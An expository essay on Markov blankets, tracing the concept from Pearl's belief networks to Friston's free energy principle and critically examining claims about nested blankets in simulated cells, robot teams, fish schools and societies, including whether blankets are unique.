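# Nested Markov Blankets and the Question of Where an Agent Ends

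## What is a Markov blanket, and how did it come to stand for an agent's boundary?

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two other sets, an inside and an outside. An observer who knows the blanket's values learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside, or vice versa. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced the idea in the 1980s to reduce the work of calculating with many uncertain quantities. Since about 2012, Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, and a number of philosophers and fellow neuroscientists have treated the blanket as the boundary between a living thing and its surroundings. They work within the free energy principle, the claim that one can describe anything that keeps a boundary with its surroundings as if it inferred what lies beyond.

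Boundaries of this kind are common. *Multiscale integration* (2019) assigns one Markov blanket to a cell, its outer membrane, and another to a human being. In Serious Science's *Neuroscientist Karl Friston on the Markov blanket, Bayesian model evidence*, Friston gives a cell, a brain, an organism and a culture as examples of systems that a blanket might enclose. A firm seems to be a candidate too, since it takes in orders and sends out goods. But a firm is made up partly of people, who are made up of cells. If all three have boundaries of the same statistical kind, which of them is the agent?

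### Conditional independence

In any town, the taller inhabitants know more words. The reason is age: small children are short and have small vocabularies. Among the nineteen-year-olds alone, height is no guide to vocabulary at all. Height and vocabulary are therefore dependent in the town as a whole, and conditionally independent given age. In symbols, A and B are conditionally independent given C when

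P(A | B, C) = P(A | C).

For someone who already knows C, learning B leaves the probability of A where it was.

Extra knowledge can also have the opposite effect. Suppose a car won't start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and the two faults are unrelated. A driver who knows the car has failed to start and then finds fuel in the tank will rightly suspect the battery. The two causes were independent until the driver learned of their common effect, and Pearl's definition has to allow for this change.

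### Pearl's blanket

Pearl wanted a compact way to reason with probabilities. In *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, Pearl (1986) observed that a complete table of probabilities for *n* yes-or-no propositions has 2ⁿ entries. Twenty propositions already need more than a million. People clearly do not carry such tables in their heads, but they can easily judge whether one thing bears on another directly or only through a third. So Pearl drew each proposition as a node in a graph, with an arrow from each node to the nodes it directly influences, and let missing arrows represent independence. Each arrow points from a parent to its child.

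Pearl then picked out a "screening neighborhood" for each node: its parents, its children, and its children's other parents. Given the values of these, the rest of the graph provides no further information about the node. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, a critical history of the concept by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, traces the name "Markov blanket" to Pearl's textbook *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), published two years later.

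A graph of seven nodes in Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), *The Markov blankets of life*, makes the definition concrete. Node 5 has two parents, nodes 2 and 3, and two children, nodes 6 and 7. Node 4 is another parent of node 5's offspring. The blanket of node 5 is therefore the set {2, 3, 4, 6, 7}, which leaves only node 1 outside. With M as a short name for that set,

P(node 5 | node 1, M) = P(node 5 | M).

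Node 1 may well affect node 5 through the other nodes, but someone who already knows the values of the five blanket nodes learns nothing more about node 5 from node 1.

Node 4 is the odd member, since no arrow joins it to node 5. It belongs in the blanket for the same reason that the fuel gauge tells the driver something about the battery: once the value of a shared child is in, its parents compete to explain it. (The figure's caption describes node 4 as one of the "parents' children", which looks like a slip. A parent's other child would be a sibling of node 5, and being a sibling does not earn a place in the blanket.)

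In this original setting, a Markov blanket simplifies calculation. Bruineberg and colleagues work through a network with eighteen hidden variables, in which estimating one would ordinarily require averaging over the other seventeen. Its blanket reduces the seventeen to six. The blanket depends on which node someone chooses to ask about, and a node can have more than one, because a blanket with a few superfluous variables added still screens off the node from the rest of the network. A minimal blanket, from which no variable can be removed without losing this screening, is called a Markov boundary.

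### Four kinds of state

Friston replaces the single node in Pearl's graph with a group of variables, the internal states. The external states are everything outside both the internal states and the blanket. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. For a cell, Friston (2013) suggests in *Life as we know it* that the sensory states are the membrane's surface and the active states are the actin filaments just beneath it, which are part of the cell's internal scaffolding. For a nervous system, Kirchhoff and colleagues name the sense organs as the sensory states and the effectors, such as muscles, as the active states.

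What separates the four kinds is which of them may directly influence which:

| Direct influence from | on internal | on sensory | on active | on external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| internal states | – | no | yes | no |
| sensory states | yes | – | yes | yes |
| active states | yes | yes | – | yes |
| external states | no | yes | no | – |

Four of the twelve possible arrows are missing. Two of these absences prevent internal and external states from influencing each other directly. The other two (internal states do not act on sensory states, and external states do not act on active ones) direct influence from the world to the senses, then to the inside, then to action, and back to the world. The "yes" entries show which arrows are allowed, but a particular system need not have them all. Bruineberg and colleagues note that other models of the loop between sensing and acting often leave out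 several of them, such as the arrow from sensory states to the external world.

Under these rules, the position of a person's arm cannot be a purely active state, because a shove from a stranger can move it. The nerve signal that reaches the muscle is a better candidate. The influences described by these rules also form a loop, which Pearl's graphs do not allow. The usual remedy is to give every variable a time stamp, so that each arrow runs forward in time and no path returns to its starting point.

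### Surprisal and variational free energy

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to what a system senses. A reading with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of about 4.6. The long-run average of surprisal is entropy, which measures how widely a system's states scatter. If the model describes a healthy human, a body temperature of 37 degrees has low surprisal. A temperature of 25 degrees has very high surprisal, and a person who stays there will soon die. Friston cares about surprisal because keeping it low over time means staying within the narrow range of conditions in which that kind of thing continues to exist.

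Calculating surprisal directly is usually hopeless, because it takes a sum over every way in which the outside world might have produced the reading. Variational inference, a technique from machine learning, works with an upper bound instead. Let *s* be what the system senses and *x* the external states, and let *q*(*x*) be a guess about the external states, in the form of a probability distribution that the internal states encode. Variational free energy is then

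F = surprisal + KL divergence = −ln p(s) + KL[ q(x) ‖ p(x | s) ].

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the guess is from the posterior, p(x | s), the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for the external states after the reading *s*. It is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise, so F can never be lower than surprisal. The two terms also combine into an expression that contains only the guess and the joint probability of *x* and *s*, so F can be calculated even when surprisal cannot. The name "free energy" comes from an analogy with statistical physics, but F is not the thermodynamic free energy that measures capacity for work.

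A hypothetical bacterium with a single receptor illustrates each term. Under its model, the probability of sugar nearby is 0.9, and the receptor fires with probability 0.9 when there is sugar and 0.1 when there is none. Suppose the receptor is silent, which has a probability of 0.18 under the model and so a surprisal of 1.71. By Bayes' rule, the probability of sugar is now 0.5. If the internal states still encode 0.9, the divergence adds 0.37, and F is 2.08.

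The bacterium can lower F in two ways. In perception, its internal states can shift until they encode 0.5, which reduces the divergence to zero and F to 1.71. Perception cannot lower F further because it does not change the reading. In action, the bacterium can swim until the receptor fires, a reading with a probability of 0.82 and a surprisal of only 0.20. Active inference is the account of perception and action as two ways of lowering F.

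Kirchhoff and colleagues state that a change in internal states can reduce only the divergence, and a change in active states can alter only the surprisal. The claim about active states holds as long as the guess keeps up with the readings. When the bacterium's receptor fires, the posterior for sugar jumps to 0.99, and F reaches 0.20 only after the internal states have changed to match that posterior.

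It takes a further argument to show why a thing with a boundary should lower its free energy. An older one held that systems which fail to do so cannot last. Friston conceded that this was somewhat tautological and reversed it, arguing that any system that exists will *appear* to minimise free energy. His proof, which he calls heuristic, assumes that the system is ergodic, meaning that the share of time it spends in each state settles to a fixed probability. Standard results on random dynamics then imply that the system tends to drift, by a winding route, towards the states it occupies most often, which are those with low surprisal.

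In a system with a Markov blanket, the internal and active states receive no arrows from the external states, so their drift cannot depend on the current external states. It can depend only on an average over the possible external states, given the blanket, and a Bayesian posterior supplies that kind of average. To an onlooker, the internal states may therefore appear to encode a guess about the outside, and their drift may appear to improve that guess. The proof offers a way to describe how such a system moves, and it adds no new mechanism to the system.

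### The primordial soup

If the argument is right, something that behaves like a living boundary should appear in almost any collection of interacting parts, provided that the parts affect only their neighbours. Friston tested this by simulating a "primordial soup" of 128 subsystems, which can be pictured as large molecules. Each has a position, a velocity and three electrochemical values that fluctuate chaotically. A subsystem responds to the electrochemical states of others only if they are within one unit of it. Subsystems repel each other strongly at close range, while a weaker force attracts those with similar electrochemical states. Friction slows them all, and a steady pull keeps them near the centre. Friston also chose a third of them at random and blocked their electrochemical influence on the rest.

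With most settings, the subsystems fly apart, then fall back and reorganise. After about 1,000 simulated seconds, they jostle gently in a loose clump. Finding a Markov blanket in the clump took four steps.

1. Friston recorded which subsystems had interacted at least once during the last 256 seconds of a 2,048-second run. The record takes the form of an adjacency matrix, a table with an entry wherever one subsystem influences another. This is the graph.
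2. From that matrix Friston computed a second one, which links each subsystem to its parents, its children and its children's other parents. This is Pearl's definition in matrix form.
3. The leading eigenvector of the second matrix gives every subsystem a score for how fully it belongs to the most densely interconnected cluster. Friston took the eight highest scorers as the internal states.
4. The second matrix then yields the blanket of those eight. Blanket members that the remaining subsystems influence count as sensory, and the others as active.

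When Friston plotted the four groups in space, the eight internal subsystems were clustered together, surrounded by the blanket. The blanket's active subsystems lay beneath the sensory ones and supported them, much as a cell's scaffolding supports its membrane. All the subsystems with blocked influence had drifted to the outer edge, and none ended up inside in any run.

The picture is striking, but less of a discovery than it first seems. Bruineberg and colleagues reproduced the shell with Friston's published code and said it should surprise nobody. When subsystems are densely packed and influence travels only short distances, a subsystem's neighbours in the graph are also its neighbours in space, so the neighbours of a tight cluster surround it. Friston also chose the number of internal subsystems, eight, and if he had chosen twelve, the boundary would have fallen elsewhere.

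Friston ran two further tests that bear on whether the shell does anything. In the first, he checked whether activity on the inside carries information about events outside. He used the electrochemical activity of the internal subsystems to predict the movements of the 82 external ones, then repeated the analysis with the external record reversed in time to remove any real match. Five external subsystems were more predictable than the best of the reversed cases, which would happen by chance with a probability of about 0.0005. The most predictable one was also the farthest away. This shows a statistical link across the blanket, but it is less clear whether to call it inference. Friston compares it to the pendulum clocks of the seventeenth-century physicist Christiaan Huygens, which fell into step through tiny movements of the beam they hung from. Friston also allows that the inside may be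 causing some of the distant events that it seems to predict.

For the second test, Friston borrowed the method of lesion studies from neuropsychology and cut off the electrochemical influence of the internal, sensory or active subsystems in turn. The intact cluster kept its shape for a further 512 seconds, but it broke up after any of the three lesions. The sensory subsystems moved into the interior when the active ones were disabled, and the internal subsystems drifted out through the blanket when they were disabled themselves. So the interactions within this cluster help to hold it together, which we could not assume of a region enclosed by an arbitrary line. But the test compared the lesioned cluster only with the same cluster intact, so it does not show whether a slightly larger or smaller interior would have held together just as well.

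### From boundary to agent

Friston's soup simulation in *Life as we know it* changed what the phrase "Markov blanket" refers to. For Pearl, a blanket was a feature of a graph drawn to reason about something else. Friston uses the term for the surface of a clump of matter. He writes that the surface of a cell may constitute a blanket, but that a candle flame cannot have one because the gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once. Bruineberg and colleagues think this step from the graph to the physical thing needs a justification that it never received, but the usage spread quickly.

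Claims about blankets also became stronger. Kirchhoff and colleagues hold that a cell whose blanket deteriorates ceases to exist, because without a blanket there would be no way to tell the cell from everything else. Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, extends the requirement from living things to things in general. On this view, anything that exists must have internal states that are statistically separable from the states around it, and hence a blanket.

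Early in their paper, Kirchhoff and colleagues link blankets to agency. Anything with a blanket will look as if it lowers its free energy, which is an upper bound on surprisal. Low surprisal means that the system's states are strong evidence for the model that predicts them, and in this framework that model is the system itself. So, they write, one can think of anything with a blanket as "some rudimentary (or possibly sophisticated) 'agent'" that optimises the evidence for its own existence.

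They word the remark carefully, using the phrase "allows us to think about" and putting "agent" in quotation marks, and later in the paper they reserve autonomy for a narrower class of systems. Even so, the remark implies that anything with a blanket has agency of some kind, and they hold that blankets are nested. Cells make up tissues, tissues make up organs, organs make up organisms, and each of these has its own blanket. A liver cell, the liver and the patient are then all rudimentary agents at the same time, and partly in the same matter. The hospital that admits the patient would be a fourth if social systems count, and Kirchhoff and colleagues say that they do.

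## How do small blankets combine into a larger one?

If every liver cell has a Markov blanket and the liver has one too, the liver's blanket has to consist of cells or parts of cells. Friston proposes that the variables describing a thing at one scale are summaries of the blankets of things at the scale below.

Friston illustrates the idea by zooming in on a solar system. From far away, a planet's position, velocity and radiation, which are averages over its surface, describe it well enough. From closer in, the surface consists of weather and geography. Closer still, commuters move in and out of a city, and each commuter has a brain whose cells have surfaces of their own. Whatever is hidden beneath a surface at one scale consists of things with their own surfaces at the next. Friston therefore never has to specify what the smallest things are, but he does have to specify the step from one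 scale to the next.

### Grouping and reducing

Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues (2021), in *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle*, summarise the step from small blankets to a larger one as two operators, G for grouping and R for reduction. Both work on a Jacobian, a table of how strongly each variable affects the rate of change of every other. Many entries must be zero, because if every variable directly influenced every other, no set of variables could screen off another.

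1. Find the variable with the densest connections and take it, with some of its closest neighbours, as the internal states of a group.
2. Find the group's blanket by Pearl's rule. Friston calls the internal states and their blanket together a "particle".
3. Repeat with the variables left over until each one belongs to a particle.
4. Drop the internal states of every particle.
5. Separate the motion of each blanket into fast and slow patterns, and keep only the slow ones.
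6. Treat the slow patterns as the variables of the next scale, and return to step 1.

Steps 1 to 3 are G, and steps 4 and 5 are R.

Dropping the internal states removes no direct interaction between particles, because particles affect one another only through their blankets. But each particle's internal states still affect its own blanket, so Friston replaces them with their average value given the blanket and treats any departure from that average as noise. This works if the internal states return to their average quickly.

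A small hypothetical case shows what step 5 does. Suppose that particle B has a blanket of two variables, b₁ and b₂, which both decay towards zero while pulling each other along:

db₁/dt = −b₁ + 0.9b₂

db₂/dt = 0.9b₁ − b₂

The average of the two decays at a rate of 0.1, and the difference between them at a rate of 1.9. Two units of time after a disturbance, the average still has 82 per cent of its original size and the difference has 2 per cent. An observer who looks only every few units sees b₁ and b₂ move as one, and loses little by recording just their average, m_B. (In the language of linear algebra, the average and the difference are eigenvectors of the blanket's Jacobian, and their decay rates come from its eigenvalues.)

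Now add a particle A with the same structure, one of whose variables pushes b₁ with a strength of 0.04. With m_A as the average of A's blanket, a little algebra gives

dm_B/dt = −0.1m_B + 0.02m_A + noise.

The noise is what remains of the fast difference within A. The new equation has the same form as the old ones: a variable decays, and others push it. Friston's general version is

dxₙ/dt = fₙ + Σₘ λₙₘxₘ + ωₙ,

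where f is a baseline flow, the λs are the couplings and ω is random fluctuation. Because this form survives the change of scale, the whole procedure can begin again with m_A and m_B in place of the original variables. Physicists call a transformation of this kind, which relates descriptions of one system at different scales, a renormalisation group.

Friston tried the procedure on the primordial soup, his simulation of 128 molecule-like subsystems. The first grouping sorted 896 variables, seven per molecule, into 128 particles, one for each molecule. The next grouping produced 18 particles, which he likens to cells. The last produced two, which he suggests one could regard as a colony of bacteria or a community.

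Those labels are loose, because only five of the 18 "cells" had any internal states, and only one of the final two particles did. The other 13 cells consisted entirely of blanket states, so they had no internal states to encode a guess about the outside. Such cells arise late in the grouping, when all the variables still unassigned lie in the blankets of particles already found. Friston also fixed the number of internal states per particle in advance, at one, four and one for the three levels.

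The procedure runs until it has assigned every variable to a particle, so it will divide any sparsely coupled system into particles of some sort, and Friston notes that his way of grouping is one of many. The slowing at larger scales is also built into the method. Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2020) write in *Parcels and particles* that things get larger and slower "by construction", since R discards whatever is fast. They had hoped to use the method to divide brain-imaging data into regions, but its theoretical foundations, and the question of whether the partition is unique, "proved too involved to support a simple and practical procedure", so they offered the work as a case study instead.

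Coarse-graining also has uses that don't require a boundary. *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (2026) describes models in which a higher level treats a sequence of lower-level states as one event, because a single-level model of a complicated world soon has too many states to compute with.

### Two agents as one

G and R start from ungrouped variables. An engineer is more likely to have several working agents already and to wonder whether they together form a single agent. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) addresses this question with the example of a team of football-playing robots. Two players are enough to show how agents combine.

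Each player has internal, sensory, active and external states. De Vries divides the sensory, active and external states into outward-facing ones, which deal with the world beyond the team, and inward-facing ones, which connect the players with one another.

| State of each player | Example | Role in the pair |
|---|---|---|
| outward sensory | camera's view of the ball and opponents | sensory |
| outward active | running, kicking | active |
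| outward external | ball, opponents, edges of the pitch | external |
| inward sensory | detection of a teammate's gesture | internal |
| inward active | a gesture that calls for the ball | internal |
| inward external | passing lane between the two players | internal |
| internal | estimate of where the ball is going | internal |

Each of the two players has four sets of blanket states. Four of the eight sets face outward and form the pair's blanket. The other four become internal to the pair, along with the space the players share and everything inside each player. A gesture by the first player is external to the second player but internal to the pair, much as a signal between the two halves of a brain is internal to the brain.

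A pass shows the route. The first player's internal states settle on passing, which produces a gesture. The gesture enters the space between the players, the second player's sensors pick it up, and the second player's internal states change in readiness for the ball. In symbols, with *s* for internal states, *u* for active, *x* for external and *y* for sensory,

s₁ → u₁ⁱⁿ → x₁ⁱⁿ ↔ x₂ⁱⁿ → y₂ⁱⁿ → s₂.

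Every link in this chain lies inside the pair. For the pair to have a blanket, nothing on the chain may depend on the ball or the opponents once the outward-facing sensory and active states are known:

P(inside | outside, outward blanket) = P(inside | outward blanket).

On a real pitch this would probably fail. An opponent who steps into the passing lane acts directly on something the table lists as internal, and one who sees the gesture learns what the pair is about to do before either of them runs or kicks. Two robots with a private radio link would come closer to having a joint blanket than two that wave at each other. De Vries presents the football team as a schematic application rather than a formal derivation, which seems right.

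### What the whole has to satisfy

De Vries gives three conditions under which a collection of agents can itself be described as an active inference agent.

Under the first, agents influence one another only through their blankets and the environment they share, with no direct link between their internal states. De Vries says this secures the collective blanket, but it seems to me that its role is slightly different.

 

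If the second robot could read the first one's memory directly, the pair would still have a blanket, because both memories lie inside it. But the robots would lose their individual blankets, and with them the nesting. The small blankets therefore depend on the ban on direct links. The large one depends on a clean division between inward-facing and outward-facing states, which the opponent in the passing lane disrupts.

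The second condition is that each agent must settle internally faster than the agents affect one another. This provides the slow variables that describe the group. In the worked example, the difference within particle A faded at a rate of 1.9, while A pushed B with a strength of only 0.04, so the difference disappeared before it could affect B much. With a coupling of 2, B would have responded to every brief fluctuation in A, and the two averages could no longer have been used to predict each other.

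De Vries infers from this averaging that larger agents respond to their surroundings more predictably than small ones. This holds when the fluctuations are independent, because the average of a hundred independent fluctuations is typically a tenth the size of any one of them. It does not hold when the fluctuations are correlated, as when a rumour sends a hundred depositors to the same bank on the same morning.

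Finally, the group must have a steady state, in which the probability distribution over its joint states no longer changes. Without one, surprisal has no fixed meaning for the group, because there are no settled probabilities to define which conditions are normal for it. Two strangers who dodge each other on a pavement interact through their senses and movements, but the pair lasts a few seconds and has no usual condition to return to. If a group meets all three requirements, the mathematics for a single agent also applies to it. The group's internal and active states tend to drift towards the conditions most probable for the group, and an observer can describe that drift as a lowering of free energy.

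Kirchhoff and colleagues also require the behaviour of the whole to feed back into the parts before it makes sense to speak of a collective blanket. They borrow the idea from synergetics, the study of how large-scale patterns form, in which a slow overall pattern constrains the fast movements of the parts that produce it. For example, a team's formation can limit where each player can usefully run. De Vries's conditions do not include such feedback, so a group could meet them and still be excluded by Kirchhoff and colleagues.

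### Sixteen cells, and then 256

In *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020) set out to show numerically that blankets of blankets can form. They began with 16 simulated cells on a plane. Each cell already has its own blanket and can take one of three roles in a larger body: internal, active or sensory. A cell secretes a different chemical signal for each role, and the signals weaken exponentially with distance.

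Every cell starts with the same prior beliefs about which signals it should detect from other cells, depending on its role:

| Role of the cell | Internal signal | Active signal | Sensory signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| internal | yes | yes | no |
| active | yes | yes | yes |
| sensory | no | yes | yes |

"Belief" here means a set of numbers in the equations that move the cell, and Palacios and colleagues stress that the description is an "as if" one. The two "no" entries are the important ones. They keep internal and sensory cells from exchanging signals, so that anything passing between the edge and the centre has to go through the active cells. (This is stricter than Friston's usual scheme, in which sensory states may act on internal states directly.)

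A cell begins without a settled role. Its internal states hold a probability for each of the three possible roles, and these probabilities generate a prediction of the signals it should detect. Free energy depends on the squared difference between the predicted and detected signals. The cell can reduce this difference by changing the probabilities, changing what it secretes or moving. If a cell gives the internal role the highest probability but detects a strong sensory signal, it may drift away from the source or take on another role.

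In the run that Palacios and colleagues present, one internal cell ended up in the centre, with active cells around it and sensory cells on the outside. Small random changes to the starting positions did not affect this layout, but changes to how fast the signals faded or how readily the cells moved did, and could produce more than one internal cell. When the cells started too far from their final arrangement, they could fail to form a bounded structure.

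The second simulation has 256 cells, grouped into 16 ensembles of 16. Each cell must now work out both its own role within its ensemble and its ensemble's role within the larger body. The same table of prior beliefs applies at both levels. An ensemble's role is the average of what its cells encode about it.

To save computing time, Palacios and colleagues simulated only 16 of the 256 cells individually. These cells formed one ensemble, and the simulation assumed that the other 15 ensembles behaved like it on average. The ensembles sorted themselves into internal, active and sensory ones, and free energy fell as they did so. In the fully simulated ensemble, the cells began to take distinct local roles after the first time step. They took much longer to agree on the ensemble's role. All 16 eventually settled on "active", though some remained uncertain until the final step. This fits the expected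 pattern of fast change within parts and slow change between them.

### Did the nesting emerge?

Two years earlier, Kirchhoff and colleagues had conceded that they had not shown nested blankets to be an emergent property. They pointed to the Palacios simulations, then under review, as a proof of principle, and described the method as "top-down" in contrast to assembling blankets from the bottom up.

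The modellers supplied the three roles, the rule about which roles may exchange signals, the two levels, and the division of the cells into groups of sixteen. Palacios and colleagues write of "explicitly writing down a Markov blanket in these priors". The modellers did not specify how many cells would take each role, which cells those would be, or how they would be arranged in space. The table of beliefs does not include a centre or a ring. The rings form because signals fade with distance, so cells that must not detect each other's signals have to stay apart, with the active cells between them.

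The shape emerged during the simulation, but the blanket was built in. The simulation shows that parts which already have the right expectations can arrange themselves to fulfil them, and that the same expectations work at two levels. It doesn't explain why the parts have those expectations, which Palacios and colleagues attribute to natural selection. That explanation is reasonable for the cells of an embryo, which inherit a common set of instructions. Palacios and colleagues also state that their result does not mean that every group of parts which minimises free energy will organise itself into levels.

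More awkwardly, the simulated body has no surroundings. Each cell's external states are the signals of the other cells, and Palacios and colleagues note that the ensemble itself has no external states. The outer ring is therefore a boundary with nothing beyond it, so nobody can check whether it screens the centre from the outside world, as a blanket is supposed to do.

The soup has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its molecules carry no beliefs about blankets, so the clump did not form by following that kind of plan, but Friston found the levels afterwards with a procedure that was bound to find some. A more convincing case would combine parts that have no instructions about a larger blanket with a test that the larger blanket could fail. Palacios and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help, blocking the formation of the higher-level blanket and measuring whether free energy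 ends up higher without it, but they left it for later work.

### From organelles to societies

The claims for nesting extend far beyond 256 cells. Kirchhoff and colleagues assign blankets to social systems, organs, organelles and molecules such as DNA. They also think a blanket can extend beyond the skin, and count the air bubble that a water boatman, an aquatic insect, carries to breathe as part of the insect's blanket. Ramstead and colleagues describe a structure that repeats "from cells to societies". Palacios and colleagues extend the idea from the quantum scale to the cosmological, and admit that this might sound fanciful.

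The evidence covers a much smaller range. For molecules and cells, it consists of the simulations above. Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues applied the recursive grouping to real brain-imaging data. Their work shows how one can divide the brain into nested parcels, but does not establish that the brain has exactly those parts. Ramstead and colleagues simulated groups of neurons that came to encode recoverable information about a stimulus, but these neurons also began with a shared model.

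For groups of whole animals, the most detailed case is a simulated school of fish. Golden shiners prefer dim water, but a single fish cannot tell which way the water gets darker. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (Heins, 2026) uses a model in which each fish swims faster in brighter light, stays near its neighbours and turns to match their direction. If two fish swim at different speeds, the difference indicates how the light changes along the line between them. A third fish off that line adds information about how the light changes in the other dimension. Together, the speeds of the fish therefore contain an estimate of which way is darker, which no single fish has.

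Heins calculated this estimate for schools of 4 to 256 fish and compared it with the true direction. Agreement was scored on a scale where 1 means the directions match and 0 means they are at right angles. It was 0.97 for schools of 64 and 0.54 for schools of 256, which spread over water where the true direction varies from place to place. When Heins shuffled the speeds among nearby fish, agreement fell almost to zero, so the information lay in which fish swam at which speed. The estimates were also overconfident in large schools. With 128 fish, the squared error was about three times what the stated uncertainty implied.

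Unlike the cells in the Palacios simulation, these fish have no expectations about their role in a larger whole, so the result is better evidence that something like inference can arise in a group. But Heins computes the estimate from a model chosen for the purpose, and the claim that the school's own movements carry out the same inference is a hypothesis. The argument also does not begin by dividing the school into internal and blanket states. Heins cites two earlier results that link the levels more directly. Waade and colleagues mapped a population of simulated active inference agents onto a single group-level agent, and Heins and colleagues derived such a mapping mathematically for the Ising model, a physics model of a magnet made of many small interacting spins.

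The scheme has much less support for human groups. Kirchhoff and colleagues, Ramstead and colleagues, and Palacios and colleagues all extend it to social life, but none of them derives or measures a blanket for a society. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) says more guardedly that social groups or colonies "could similarly be conceptualized" as having blankets.

Ramstead and colleagues write that when the parts of a system share a generative model, the arrangement with the lowest free energy for each part also has the lowest free energy for the whole. This condition is one reason to doubt that the step from cells to societies is small. The cells of a body share a genome, and a firm's staff can share an organisation chart. But the buyer and seller of a house, who also belong to one society, expect and want different things from the sale, and what suits one need not suit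 the other or their society.

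## How many blankets does one system have?

Whether a system has a unique Markov blanket is two separate questions. A chosen set of variables usually has only one minimal blanket, but the mathematics does not determine which set to choose, and even a very small system offers dozens of candidates. In a house sale, for example, the buyer might have a blanket, but so might the buyer and the seller together, or the buyer and the bank that lends the money.

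### One inside, one boundary

Pearl proved in 1988 that each variable has exactly one Markov boundary if the distribution is strictly positive, meaning that every combination of values has a probability above zero. Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007) applied this theorem to machine learning in *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time*. Liu and Liu (2018) extended the uniqueness result to sets of several variables in *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables*.

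To prove that the minimal blanket is unique, suppose that an inside had two different ones, M₁ and M₂. In a strictly positive distribution, the variables they share would be enough to screen off the inside. But the shared set is smaller than either blanket, so neither would be minimal.

The step about shared variables fails when two variables carry exactly the same information. Suppose a greenhouse has a Celsius display, a Fahrenheit display, and a fan whose speed depends on the temperature. Someone who has read the Celsius display learns nothing more about the fan from the Fahrenheit one, and vice versa. The fan therefore has two boundaries of one variable each, with no variable in common. This distribution is not strictly positive, because 20 °C never appears alongside 50 °F.

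Exact copies of this kind are rare in measured data. Nilsson and colleagues argue that nearly all physical measurements contain noise, which gives every combination of readings some probability. Wang and Wang (2017), in *Causal inference in degenerate systems*, proved that a little noise restores uniqueness. They pick one of the competing boundaries and add noise to every variable outside it, which leaves the one they picked as the only boundary. For example, if the Fahrenheit display flickers slightly, the Celsius display is the fan's boundary, and vice versa.

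Uniqueness has exceptions, but they are well understood and mostly avoidable. However, the theorem applies only after someone has chosen what counts as the inside, and it doesn't show how to make that choice.

### A chain of seven variables

Take seven variables in a row, numbered 1 to 7, with a direct link only between neighbours:

1 – 2 – 3 – 4 – 5 – 6 – 7

*Two generalizations of Markov blankets* (Cohen and Parmentier, 2019) explains that in an undirected graph like this one, the boundary of any set consists of its neighbours outside the set. Variable 4 has the boundary {3, 5}. For a larger set, Liu and Liu's rule is to combine the members' boundaries and then remove the members. The boundaries of 3, 4 and 5 are {2, 4}, {3, 5} and {4, 6}. Combining them gives {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, and removing 3, 4 and 5 leaves {2, 6}.

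| Inside | Boundary | Left outside |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3, 5 | 1, 2, 6, 7 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 2, 6 | 1, 7 |
| 2, 3 | 1, 4 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 3, 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 6, 7 |

Each of these insides has many blankets but only one minimal blanket, its boundary. A blanket for variable 4 must contain 3 and 5 and can also include any combination of 1, 2, 6 and 7, which makes 16 blankets. Fifteen of them leave at least one variable outside. The counts below are of insides, each with its minimal blanket.

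A connected inside is an unbroken stretch of the chain. There are 28 such stretches, with seven of length one, six of length two, and so on up to the whole chain. Four of them (1–7, 1–6, 2–7 and 2–6) leave nothing outside once any neighbours are counted as part of the blanket. The other 24 each have a blanket with something beyond it.

The first two insides in the table are nested, since {4} lies within {3, 4, 5}. The last two, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, overlap without nesting because they share only variable 3. Variable 4 is in the boundary of {2, 3} but in the inside of {3, 4}, so whether it is a boundary variable depends on which inside is meant.

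Only a minority of the pairs here are nested, although the literature on cells, organs and organisms emphasises nesting. The 24 insides form 276 pairs. In 101 of these, one inside contains the other. In 53, the two overlap without nesting, and in the remaining 122 they share no variable. Friston's grouping procedure never produces overlap without nesting, because it assigns every variable to exactly one particle at each level. The neat hierarchy that results is therefore partly a product of that rule. Human groups often overlap without nesting. For example, a hospital ward and a trade union may share some nurses, though neither contains the other.

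### How the number grows

In a chain of *n* variables, where *n* is at least four, n(n + 1)/2 − 4 connected groups can serve as an interior with something left beyond their boundary. For 20 variables that is 206, few enough for a computer to list immediately. The number grows much faster when the variables have more neighbours, because there are many more ways to form a connected group. In Friston's primordial soup, there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose an interior of eight from the 128 subsystems, and his method picked one without comparing it with the rest.

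The number grows further if the inside can move. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) argue that a theory of things needs moving blankets, because a flame or a wave passes through matter without keeping any of it. A fixed inside of one variable has seven possible positions on the chain. A one-variable inside that can stay put or shift by one place at each step has 77,923 possible histories over ten moments.

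Beck and Ramstead write that detecting blankets is NP-hard even when the blankets do not move, because the number of candidates grows combinatorially. If a problem is NP-hard, a method that solved every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size would also give fast methods for a huge class of other difficult problems. Nobody knows of such a method. But a large number of candidates does not by itself make a search hard. For example, a phone can quickly find the shortest route between two addresses in a city, even though the number of possible routes is astronomical.

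Finding the boundary is quick once someone has the graph and has picked an inside, and Cohen and Parmentier give efficient algorithms for more general versions of the task. Getting the graph from data is harder. Chickering, Heckerman and Meek proved in *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (2004) that it is NP-hard to find the simplest network that reproduces a distribution exactly, even for a learner who can consult an oracle about which variables are independent given which others.

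That result concerns the worst case. Beck and Ramstead cite *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* by Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019) to support their claim, but the review also describes a standard method that starts with every variable linked to every other, then deletes the link between any two variables it finds to be independent given some set of the others. This method works for at least tens of thousands of variables when the graph is sparse and the statistics are simple enough.

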